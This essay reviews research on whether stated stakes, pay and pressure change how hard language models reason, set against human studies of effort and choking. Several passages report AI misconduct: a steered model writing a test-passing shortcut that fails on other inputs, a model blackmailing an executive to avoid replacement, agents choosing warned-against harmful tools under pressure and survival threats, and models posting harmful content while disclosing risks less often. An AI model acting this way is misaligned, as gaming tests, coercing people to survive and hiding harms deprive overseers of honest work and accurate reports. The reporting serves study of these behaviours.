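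Holding the problem fixed matters because attempts at easy problems tend to be both short and successful. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful and failed attempts lasted about equally long overall. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts were about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, while models' successful attempts were about 24 per cent shorter. The table converts Wang's estimates into percentages.

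| Task | People's successes compared with failures | Models' successes compared with failures |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (not statistically significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The relational task does not fit the pattern, but its results for models are fragile because each model made only five to eight mistakes. When Wang analysed people and models together, using only the problems they shared, the models' successful attempts on this task were shorter than their failed ones, and people and models differed on all three tasks.

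Some people who failed the ARC puzzles gave up early, while others worked hard. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed reasoning differed from their successful reasoning even at the same length. It contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" on the ARC puzzles and was more repetitive on the relational task.

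Wang explains the difference with the cost-benefit rule. A person may stop when another minute no longer seems likely to help, while a model may have learned to treat another step as worthwhile long after it has stopped making progress. Its training may also have rewarded long answers for something other than their accuracy.

However, longer failures do not by themselves show bad judgement. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of finding the answer at each step, recognises it when it appears, and gives up after ten steps. Its successes will last 3.8 steps on average and its failures will all last ten, even if ten steps is the best limit. The human result is harder to explain with this model, and suggests that many people who fail either give up early or accept a wrong answer too quickly.

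Wang's data can't show which explanation is right. Each model attempted each problem only once, so Wang could only compare different models on the same problem, and a model that succeeds may differ from one that fails in many other ways. The human data can't settle the question either, because they don't identify individuals. The four models with the most data also solved only 5 to 20 per cent of the ARC puzzles that Wang could score, so most of what they wrote was in failed attempts. Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen token budgets on the same problem, which would show whether extra reasoning raises its chance of success.

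Evidence of the same tendency is weaker in AI agents that look up information. *How AI agents search* (2026) found that correct answers usually came with shorter searches and fewer repeated queries than wrong ones. The effects were generally small and varied between agents.

### Why a match on difficulty says little about stakes

In the cost-benefit rule, an agent continues while S × Δp > c. A harder problem can justify more steps because each further step still raises the chance of success (Δp). The stakes (S) are a separate factor. If training gives every right answer the same reward, a model can learn which problems benefit from more thought without learning anything about stakes.

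The comparisons with people can't detect this. Suppose that an agent's effort n on a problem follows

ln n = a + b × difficulty + ε × ln S

where a is its usual level of effort, b is its response to difficulty and ε is its stakes elasticity. If every problem in an experiment is worth the same, the last term is the same for all of them and has no effect on the correlation with human times. A model that ignores stakes (ε = 0) gets exactly the same correlation as one that would think ten times longer when 100 times as much was at stake (ε = 0.5).

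The Nairobi students took longer on all six tasks with the high bonus than with the standard one, but the order of the tasks from quickest to slowest did not change. The logarithms of the two sets of times have a correlation above 0.99. A model whose token counts matched one set would match the other almost equally well, so we could not tell from the match which bonus the students had been offered.

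Wang's results suggest that people and models can already differ in when they give up on a problem, even if they agree on which ones are hard. Higher stakes should delay giving up, because they make a small remaining chance of success worth pursuing for longer. Measuring a model's ε requires giving it the same problem with different amounts at stake.

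## Do models think harder when told that more is at stake?

Several teams have given models the same problem while changing what the prompt says about its importance or the payment for solving it. In all of these experiments, the model receives no reward for a right answer. It might still respond to the stated stakes, because models learn from text written by people, and people in Nairobi took about 40 per cent longer when their bonus rose a hundredfold.

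### Shorter reasoning about important projects

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 21 language models to play a manager who assigns special projects to either an employee or an AI system. Each prompt gave the difference in the two workers' expected accuracy, how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work (on a scale from −100 to 100), and whether the project had low, medium or high stakes for the organisation. Each model made the decision 40 times for each of the 315 combinations of accuracy and enjoyment at each level of stakes.

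Ten of the models reason before they answer and report how many tokens they use. Nine of them used fewer reasoning tokens at high stakes than at low stakes, and the tenth, Google's Gemini 4, used more.

The obvious explanation is that high stakes made the decision easier, because accuracy then mattered much more than enjoyment. The same study put these decisions to 600 people, who treated one point of accuracy as worth about 3 points of enjoyment at low stakes, about 4 at medium stakes and about 6 at high stakes. Suppose someone with these weights must choose between an AI system that is 10 points more accurate and an employee who would enjoy the project 40 points more than their usual work. At low stakes, the extra accuracy is worth about 30 points of enjoyment, so the employee gets the project. At medium stakes, it is worth about 40, which nearly equals the employee's extra enjoyment and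 makes the decision hard. At high stakes, it is worth about 60, so the AI system gets the project.

All 21 models gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, and 20 of them shifted further than people did. At high stakes, 11 models gave one point of accuracy more weight than 20 points of enjoyment. Accuracy differed in steps of 5 points and enjoyment never exceeded 100, so a manager with these preferences would pick the more accurate worker regardless of enjoyment.

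Even at high stakes, all ten models used more tokens when accuracy and enjoyment favoured different workers. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, because if enjoyment had stopped mattering, the conflict should not have increased token use. The models may have described the conflict before dismissing it, or some of them may still have been weighing the two sides.

A better test would use only the 140 combinations in which accuracy and enjoyment favour the same worker. The sensible decision in those combinations is the same at any stakes, so if the models still reasoned less at high stakes, an easier choice could not fully explain it. Collins and colleagues compared stakes levels across all the projects together, but their data should be enough to run this test.

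Their token analysis was exploratory, and the prompt invited the models to think only briefly. They also made people wait at least five seconds before answering, so they could not compare people's thinking times directly with the models' token counts. The result shows that calling a task "high stakes" doesn't automatically lengthen a model's reasoning. It can't provide a stakes elasticity comparable to the one from Nairobi, because changing the stakes here also changed which decision was best, which it didn't in Nairobi.

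### Fifty cents for a right answer

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested the effect of promised pay on problems whose answers don't depend on the stakes. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight "real-effort" tasks, which economists use to measure how hard people work. These included adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving a small sudoku. One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there was no pay. Two more prompts repeated these conditions but told the model it was a human participant. A fifth mentioned neither pay nor human participants.

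The models got 68.6 per cent right with pay and 68.1 per cent without it. When the prompt called them human, they got 68.6 per cent right either way. Each average covers 3,680 answers, and the reported standard errors make an average gain of more than about 2 percentage points unlikely. (Some of the p-values in the paper are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages alone show how small the differences were.)

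The design left little room for higher stakes to improve accuracy. On four of the tasks, the models already got at least 90 per cent right. They got only 25 to 37 per cent right on sudoku, counting zeros and copying strings of symbols, but more effort might not fix some of these failures. For example, Belotti and colleagues blame models' general difficulty with counting and their tendency to alter unusual strings.

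Sudoku should benefit from longer reasoning, but the experiment allowed only 2,048 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, and counted anything longer as wrong. A model that responded to the money by reasoning for 3,000 tokens would have scored worse. Belotti and colleagues also set effort to "high" for models with an adjustable reasoning budget, so they may already have been reasoning for about as long as the limit allowed. If an effort setting only caps how much a model reasons, as *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* argues, the token limit was probably the bigger obstacle.

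Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have "no effort margin to adjust", because each query triggers a fixed process. That can't be true of reasoning models in general, since the length of their reasoning depends on the prompt, as it did for the managers' decisions. Belotti and colleagues recorded token use but compared the pay conditions only on accuracy, so their results can't show whether pay made any model reason longer.

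The result also doesn't separate models from people, since even the high bonus in Nairobi clearly improved accuracy on only one task. Belotti and colleagues suggest that researchers could use pay to detect AI systems posing as participants in online experiments, because pay should change only the humans' performance. That test would probably mistake many people for AI systems.

### Tips, threats and a trillion dollars

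Harder questions leave more room for improvement. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from Google and OpenAI on 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. Only OpenAI's o4-mini was a reasoning model. Each model answered every question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions, including a $1,000 tip, a trillion-dollar tip, a threat to punch the model and a claim that the answer was very important to the user's career.

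No addition to the prompt helped consistently. Only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant on the science questions, and 10 of 40 on the engineering questions. Fourteen of these 15 involved Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of the differences were drops in accuracy caused by distraction. One prompt included an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. The Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question. The most notable gain, almost 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on engineering, came from a prompt that offered a billion dollars. That prompt also mentioned a mother with cancer and a predecessor who had been killed for careless work, so it's unclear from the experiment which part helped.

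Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points and fell by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues take this as evidence that a prompt can unpredictably help on one question and hurt on another. Much of this variation could be chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 25 trials has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The science questions alone provide 7,920 comparisons between a prompt with an addition and the plain prompt, so some very large swings would appear even if the additions had no effect.

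In an earlier study, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) varied the size of the tip more finely. They gave 11,000 classification questions to ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

| Added sentence | Llama 2, smallest | Llama 2, middle | Llama 2, largest | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
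| $10 tip | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 tip | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

The smallest model did much better when offered any tip than when told it would get none, but all three Llama models did worse as the tip grew from $10 to $1,000. ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed. These models are now old and didn't write out long reasoning, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show why comparing one tip with no tip isn't enough. If a model were responding to the value of a right answer, $1,000 should have helped at least as much as $10.

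Emotional language in prompts also has small effects on accuracy. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that sentences expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity changed accuracy by at most about 2 per cent. According to *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), making the emotion stronger has little further effect.

### Models choose the paid task but don't reliably do it better

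A promise of money has a much clearer effect on which task a model picks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,305 small tasks ranging from explaining computer code to counting from one to a billion. When asked, the models rated their motivation higher if the prompt promised $1,000 for success and lower if it called the task pointless.

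The researchers then offered the models pairs of tasks, attached a sentence to one task in each pair, and told the models to choose one of the two tasks and do it.

| Sentence attached to the task | How often the models chose that task |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A $1,000 reward for success | 81% |
| A threat of punishment | 62% |
| Trying hard would make no difference | 12.5% |

All five models favoured the task with the $1,000 reward, from 68 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 95 per cent for the small open model Mistral 7B. But when the models had only one task, promising money did not reliably make their answers better or longer. A user who mentions $1,000 next to one of two tasks gives a strong hint about which one they want done, but no hint about how to do it well.

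The one exception among the encouraging prompts was a threat to take money away, which consistently made answers longer. For every model but Llama 3.1, the threat also raised effort and performance more than a promise of money did. Nahum and colleagues compare this to loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about a loss than an equal gain.

Discouraging prompts worked more reliably, reducing the length and quality of answers in all five models. One prompt described the task as probably too difficult and said there was "no point in trying hard". This lowers the stated gain from effort (Δp in the cost-benefit rule) without changing the stakes, though a model could also interpret it as an instruction to do less. Another prompt called the task meaningless, which is closer to a statement of low stakes. Its effect suggests that making a model do less than usual may be easier than making it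 do more.

None of the five models is a reasoning model, so the lengths are those of the answers, which the researchers capped at 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, for quality and apparent effort. It may have rated longer or more enthusiastic answers as showing more effort even when they involved no more useful work.

### Paying for a particular kind of answer

The largest effect of stated pay on a recent model comes from an experiment in which the prompt said which answers would earn the bonus. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three models to label short texts about people, using only what the text said. Some texts named a celebrity but gave no information about the person's job. One said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. The correct occupation label was therefore "cannot determine", but OpenAI's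 GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her an entertainer.

Wang and Song compared the names of 995 public figures with invented names in the same texts. With the standard instructions, Luna gave the person's real occupation 17.0 per cent of the time when the text used their real name, and never when it used an invented one. Wang and Song then added one sentence to the instructions. The table shows how many percentage points more often Luna gave the person's real details under their real name than under an invented one.

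| Added sentence | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as you can | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Annotators with low accuracy lose their place | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| A bonus for every definite label | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

The bonus raised unsupported occupation labels by 12.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.4 to 15.5) and the threat raised them by 8.7 (5.6 to 11.8). Both effects also appeared in a set of 695 celebrities held back to confirm the first findings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly ever added unsupported details, whichever sentence was added to the prompt.

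The bonus raised the stakes but also rewarded definite labels, which gave Luna a reason to avoid "cannot determine" despite the original instructions. A person who wanted the bonus would also have guessed more often. The threat is closer to a test of stakes alone, because it asked for accuracy without favouring a particular label. Wang and Song suggest that Luna took accuracy to mean agreement with the facts about the celebrity. Almost all of the labels it gave without support from the text were true of that person. Raising the stated stakes can therefore make a model pursue the wrong goal more strongly.

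Neither effect shows that Luna thought for longer, because Wang and Song ran all three models at a medium effort setting and measured the labels they gave. By comparison, the speed instruction, which called for less deliberation, raised unsupported occupation labels by only 3 points. If the threat had simply made Luna more careful, unsupported labels should have become less common.

### Larger sums, more cautious choices

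Models' choices between a safe option and a risky one also depend on the stated sums. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered six models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble that was equally likely to pay 50 per cent more or 50 per cent less than its average payoff. That average ranged from $10 to $10 million. The researchers varied the sure amount to find how much of the average each model would give up for certainty.

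| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | close to 0% | close to 0% |

At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would take a sure $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. People also become more cautious as real sums grow, so the four models that became more cautious may be imitating patterns in human text. Their later training may also have taught them to be careful when a decision has large consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

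In a second experiment, nine models were offered gambles over points in a game. Depending on the prompt, they were told that the final score would determine money for a person, extra computing hardware for an AI system, or how strongly an AI system's later responses would be steered towards helpfulness. Eight models reacted to at least one of these consequences, nearly always by becoming more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol reacted to none of them, although it had become more cautious when the dollar amounts grew. The paper takes no position on whether any model treats the consequences as real.

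Stakes have less consistent effects on how models share money. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then both get nothing. A player who expects larger sums to make rejection less likely might offer a smaller share as the sum grows. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models at different stakes, and only one steadily lowered its ultimatum offers as the sum grew. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, so half did not respond as expected even to the risk of rejection. Telling models to decide like a human generally made their ultimatum offers more generous.

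### What can an unpaid promise show?

In the experiments on choice, many models used what the prompt said about stakes to choose a task, a worker or a gamble, so the weak effects on accuracy can't be explained simply by models ignoring that information. But models that are more cautious with large sums don't necessarily think longer about them. In the study by Collins and colleagues, models gave accuracy more weight at high stakes, and most of them reasoned less.

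A model can respond to a promise of money without wanting the money. It may be imitating people, repeating a habit from training, or treating the promise as a clue to what the user wants, so a longer answer wouldn't prove that it values the reward. Even if the promise doesn't change the answer, the model might still be able to learn to respond to stakes.

Stated stakes still matter in practice, because they are often the only stakes a model can detect. But none of these experiments gives an emergency agency good reason to rely on a model searching harder when told that thousands of lives depend on its evacuation plan. The agency would do better to choose a higher effort setting, which can double or triple the amount of reasoning a model does, or to pay for more samples.

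A fair test of stated stakes would use problems with fixed answers that models often get wrong but can solve with longer reasoning. It would allow plenty of tokens, compare several levels of stakes and report how long the models reasoned at each level. Belotti and colleagues used problems with fixed answers but set a tight token limit. Collins and colleagues counted reasoning tokens but used decisions whose best answer changed with the stakes.

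### Varying the reward during training

None of these studies varied trained stakes, and even a perfect experiment of that kind would leave them out. To test them, researchers could train three copies of a reasoning model on the same problems. Each prompt would begin with a number V, such as 1, 10 or 100, that gives the value of a right answer. They would assign V at random so that a high value did not signal a harder problem. The copies would differ only in their rewards, where k is a fixed penalty per token.

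| Copy | Reward for a right answer | Length penalty per token | Expected effect of a higher V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | V | k | Longer reasoning |
| B | V | V × k | No change |
| C | 1 | k | No change |

Copy A would learn that extra reasoning is more worthwhile when V is high. Copy B would receive equally large rewards, but its penalty would rise in proportion, so a difference between A and B would show that the ratio of reward to penalty matters. Copy C would show how the model responds to the numbers when they are unrelated to its reward. The training algorithm would have to preserve the scale of the rewards, as Dr. GRPO does.

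The researchers would then give each copy new problems, each at all three values, without any further reward. A copy's stakes elasticity would be the slope of a line relating the logarithm of its token count to the logarithm of V. Based on the earlier worked examples, copy A should ideally reason 3 to 21.5 times longer at V = 100 than at V = 1, depending on how quickly errors fall. Peng and colleagues needed only a small model and 2,470 problems to study length penalties, so a first version of this experiment need not be expensive.

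A further test would replace the number with a statement in words, such as "a patient's treatment depends on the answer." If copy A then reasoned longer than copy C, training on numerical values would have taught it something about importance more generally. If copy A responded only to the numbers, it would have learned little more than another effort setting. Researchers could also compare human and machine elasticities by paying people in proportion to V for solving the same problems.

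## Is there anything in AI like choking under pressure?

Higher stakes sometimes make people worse at things they can normally do, which psychologists call choking. This differs from the failure in Nairobi, where students thought longer but mostly got the same answers. If language models choked, they would be least reliable on the most important tasks, and a user who explained why a task mattered could make the answer worse.

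### A bonus close to a month's spending

In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues randomly assigned 87 residents of a rural town in India to one of three levels of pay for six games. A very good score in a game earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. A good score earned half as much, and a lower score earned nothing. The average person in rural India spent 495 rupees a month, so someone in the best-paid group who did very well at all six games would have earned nearly five months' spending.

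Three games tested motor skill: steering a steel ball past holes in a tilting maze (Labyrinth), throwing tennis balls at a target (Dart Ball), and spreading two rods to drop a ball into the furthest slot (Roll-Up). Two required concentration: repeating a sequence of coloured lights (Simon) and recalling the last three digits of a list that stopped without warning (the digits game). The sixth, Packing Quarters, was a puzzle in which players fitted nine quarter circles into a frame.

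| Game | Very good scores, 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | 25.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Simon | 32.1% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Last three digits | 42.9% | 36.7% | 20.7% |
| Labyrinth | 21.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Dart Ball | 10.7% | 23.3% | 6.9% |
| Roll-Up | 21.4% | 20.0% | 3.5% |
| Average | 25.6% | 22.2% | 6.3% |

Raising the pay from 4 to 40 rupees made little difference overall, but at 400 rupees people achieved only a quarter as many very good scores as at 4. Each group had about 29 people, so the figures for single games are imprecise, because one person makes up about 3.5 per cent of a group. The average across games is more reliable, and the fall was broadly similar from game to game. Ariely and colleagues had expected high pay to help with the two concentration games, because motivated people might stay focused for longer, but scores fell there too.

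A second experiment tested 24 MIT students at two levels of pay. After some unpaid practice, each student did two four-minute tasks for up to $30 each and again for up to $300 each. In one task, they searched grids of 12 numbers for the two that added up to 10. In the other, they alternated between two keys as fast as they could. With the larger payment, they did better at key-pressing but worse at adding. They were therefore trying harder, which was enough to improve their performance on a task that needed only effort.

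An audience can have a similar effect. In Chicago, 39 students solved anagrams for 33 cents each, sometimes in private and sometimes in front of the group. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three in private and 0.67 in public, although the pay was the same.

In Nairobi, the high bonus did not significantly lower scores on any task. The type of task may explain why the results differed from those in India. The Nairobi students had plenty of time, so someone who lost concentration could read the question again. Players in India had a time limit or a fixed number of attempts, so a lapse could make them miss the prize.

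### Why people choke

*Choking under pressure* (Yu, 2015) reviews several explanations for choking, all of which may be partly right. One is that worry takes up working memory, the limited capacity to hold and use information in the mind. On tasks such as mental arithmetic, the performance of people with a lot of working memory can drop the most under pressure, because their usual methods depend on it.

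Pressure can also make people pay attention to a skill they perform better without thinking about it. An expert golfer putts without thinking about each part of the stroke. Under pressure, the golfer may start to control it step by step, as a beginner would, and putt worse. The psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues found that expert golfers putted better when a second task took their attention off the stroke. Beilock and Thomas Carr also found that people choked less after practising in conditions that made them self-conscious.

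Behavioural economists tend to attribute choking to over-arousal, in which a large reward activates the brain and body beyond the level at which they work best. In a brain-imaging study by Mobbs and colleagues, people chased prey in a game like Pac-Man for either 50 pence or £5. They caught the £5 prey less often. Activity in the midbrain, which contains many cells that release dopamine, was linked to worse performance.

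Chib and colleagues suggest that people choke because they fear loss. When they offered people a larger reward for a motor task, activity rose in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in motivation. Once people began the task, a larger reward reduced activity there. The people who were most averse to losses on a separate measure also choked the most. But Yu describes a later study by Lee and Grafton that found no link between loss aversion and choking in another motor game. The people who choked in that study tended to be impulsive, and their motor cortex was less closely coordinated with a frontal region involved in control.

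In *A neural basis of choking under pressure*, Smoulder, Marino and colleagues studied choking in a physical skill in more detail by recording from individual neurons. They trained three rhesus monkeys to make reaches that had to be both fast and accurate. A cue showed whether success would earn a small, medium, large or "jackpot" reward. All three succeeded more often for large rewards than for small ones, but less often for jackpots than for large rewards.

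The researchers considered whether jackpots might produce a weak reward signal in the motor cortex, but found no sign of this. About 60 per cent of the 459 neurons they recorded responded steadily more or steadily less as the reward grew, up to and including the jackpot. Only 4 per cent were most active for medium rewards.

The problem was in the signals that prepared the movement. As the reward rose from small to large, the patterns of activity for different targets became more distinct, but with a jackpot they became more alike again. The monkey was more likely to stop short of the target when the pattern before a reach was less distinct.

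### The trouble with the Yerkes–Dodson law

Explanations based on arousal often cite the Yerkes–Dodson law, which comes from a 1908 experiment in which rodents learned to avoid the part of a cage that gave electric shocks. They learned fastest when the shocks were of medium strength. In the modern version of the law, performance rises with arousal up to a peak and then falls, and the peak comes at a lower level of arousal on difficult tasks.

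The law predicts little unless researchers know where the peak is. When high pay failed to help with the concentration games in India, Ariely and colleagues suggested that 400 rupees might have pushed people past even a high peak. That is possible, but the law could also have explained higher scores, by placing the peak further along. The comparison also used pay as a stand-in for arousal.

Reward size seems to be a poor measure of pressure. *Under pressure*, which compares high-stakes behaviour in humans and other species, reports that monkeys choked only when jackpots were both rare (5 per cent of trials) and ten times the average reward. A reward of the same size could therefore help or harm performance depending on how often it came up.

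The 1908 experiment also measured how quickly animals learned, whereas choking affects skills already learned. An earlier report on the reaching task, *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, suggests that brain chemicals such as dopamine and norepinephrine could explain choking in both physical and mental tasks. It adds that choking may have more than one cause.

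To show over-arousal in an AI model, researchers would have to find both a drop in its score at high stakes and something inside the model that rises with the stakes and causes the drop.

### What a language model lacks

A language model has no hormones or heartbeat, and no dopamine system that a large reward could overstimulate. A model that only writes text also has no movements for pressure to disrupt. Its parameters stay fixed while it answers, even if the prompt mentions a reward. The software running the model controls how randomly each token is chosen, and that setting normally stays the same when the stakes rise. Pressure can therefore affect a model only through the text it processes and the internal activity that text produces.

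Some human explanations of choking have a possible counterpart even so.

| Explanation in people | Possible counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Worry takes up working memory | Text about the consequences distracts from the task |
| Attention disrupts an automatic skill | The model reasons at length about something it could answer directly |
| A large reward causes over-arousal | Activity linked to emotion concepts alters the output |
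| People fear losing the reward | The model imitates how people write about losses |

Some Gemini models that received an email threatening shutdown replied to the email instead of answering the question, which is some evidence of distraction. Over-arousal seems the least likely of the four to apply to a machine, but researchers have studied its possible counterpart in AI in the most detail.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

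Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for the internal activity behind a model's apparent emotions. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters felt each emotion, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. The pattern characteristic of each emotion is its emotion vector. In tests on a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion.

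The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user tells the model how much of the painkiller Tylenol they took and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose towards a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the model replied. Only the number in the message changed, so the vectors were tracking how dangerous the situation was. This test is the closest the study comes to changing the stated stakes, but it measured the vectors and not the quality of the advice.

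The "desperate" vector responds to scarcity and failure. It became active during a long coding session when the model wrote in its reasoning that it was using up its token budget. In another test, the researchers gave the model programming tasks that no honest solution could satisfy. One task was to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model first wrote a correct program that was too slow. It then found that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The vector's activation was low on the first attempt, rose with each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut had passed.

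To test whether the vectors caused any of this, the researchers used steering, which artificially strengthens or weakens a pattern while the model works. Strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. Weakening "calm" also increased cheating, and the model's text then included outbursts in capital letters. But when the researchers strengthened "desperate", the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical even as cheating rose, so a person reading the output could miss the change.

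Steering had similar effects in a test of blackmail. An early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and could threaten to reveal an executive's affair. It did so in 22 per cent of cases without steering, more often when steered towards "desperate" and less often when steered towards "calm". A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its means of blackmail. This resembles the Yerkes–Dodson curve, in that a plan worked worse past a certain level of activation, but it is a single result and does not measure skill at ordinary tasks.

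Emotion vectors also differ from human arousal in how long they last. A golfer's heart may still be racing several minutes after a bad shot. Anthropic found that the vectors are mainly "local", meaning they reflect the emotion most relevant to what the model is reading or about to write, rather than continuously tracking the model's own state. If the model writes a story, they reflect the character's emotions and may then return to the assistant's.

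*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the vectors also do less than human emotions. In people and other animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors only change the model's output. The paper adds that each emotion has a consistent pattern in the model, while neuroscientists find that human brain activity varies a good deal from one instance of an emotion to the next. Neither side claims that the study shows a model feeling anything.

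A language model may therefore have something like arousal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal activity that rises with danger or repeated failure and changes what the model does. The later stages of Claude's training reduced the activity of intense emotions such as "exasperated" and increased that of quieter ones such as "reflective". But choking requires a loss of skill, and a model that cheats on an impossible task may still program as well as before.

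### Losing a skill or switching methods

A person under pressure can do worse by carrying out the same method less well or by switching to a worse method. Only the first, such as a golfer missing an easy putt, is choking in the strict sense. The paid participants in the study that Camerer and Hogarth describe did the second when they abandoned a reliable formula for their own judgement. Removing the pressure may restore a lost skill, while a bad choice of method may be easier to prevent by blocking the shortcut or checking for it.

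Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, designed a test that measures only the choice of method. An agent has a task and two tools, and its instructions explain that either tool would achieve the goal. One tool is safe. The other is harmful, and the instructions warn the agent against using it. The researchers then apply one of six kinds of pressure:

- too little time
- financial losses or incentives
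- a shortage of resources
- a threat to the agent's own survival
- a chance to gain power or autonomy
- suggestions about whether anyone is evaluating the agent

The researchers examined four models closely, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and all four chose the harmful tool more often under high pressure than under none. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 79 per cent of the time under pressure. Both tools are easy to use, so these choices don't show a loss of skill. The agents may have switched partly because the safe tool returned an error message even when they used it correctly. An agent that kept failing with the safe tool was in much the same position as Claude with its impossible tests.

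The choice also depended on how obvious the harm was. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, o4-mini chose them 59.3 per cent of the time, up from 15.8 per cent, although the warnings had not changed.

### Threatened with elimination

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a simulation where they chose memes about news events and decided which online community to post them in, earning points called karma. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they mocked a disability or made false claims about a real person. In the high-pressure version, a model had to reach a karma target or leave the simulation. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points.

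The models did not get worse at understanding their task under high pressure. Averaged across the ten models, reported accuracy in understanding the events was 65.5 per cent at low pressure and 65.4 per cent at high pressure. Their choice of community improved slightly, from about 50 to 56 per cent. They switched to harmful memes from the first round, with no clear drift over time, so the switch was not a gradual breakdown under pressure.

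A follow-up with three of the models separated the parts of the high-pressure prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive instruction to earn karma | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Higher target, no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Elimination rule in calm language | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
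| Aggressive wording added to the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

If the models had been reacting to something like panic, the threatening language should have had its own effect, but only the rule clearly had one. The threat to the model's own survival also seems inessential. When the same three models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes more often than they had chosen them, by an average of 9.1 points. These tests used only 33 events, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

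The models' final results can look like choking. At high pressure, the return on investment fell for six of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's fell by more than four-fifths. GPT-5.1 had taken more risks, which a player facing elimination can have a reason to do, but someone who saw only its score might conclude that it had lost its ability to play. Harmful memes ran a 30 per cent risk of removal and a loss of karma, and in all 98 events the best harmful meme had a lower expected payoff than the best harmless one. However, harmful memes that stayed up earned about 12 per cent more on average than funny, harmless ones.

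The models also became less open about what they were doing. GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or harm before every harmful choice at low pressure, but before only 43 per cent of harmful choices at high pressure. Sakib and colleagues note that this change in what the model writes may not reflect what it recognises internally.

### Negotiating against the clock

Deadlines are a better test of whether pressure disrupts a skill, because researchers can check whether the model has the skill when it has no time limit. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, including salary, signing bonus and start date. Each pair had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud.

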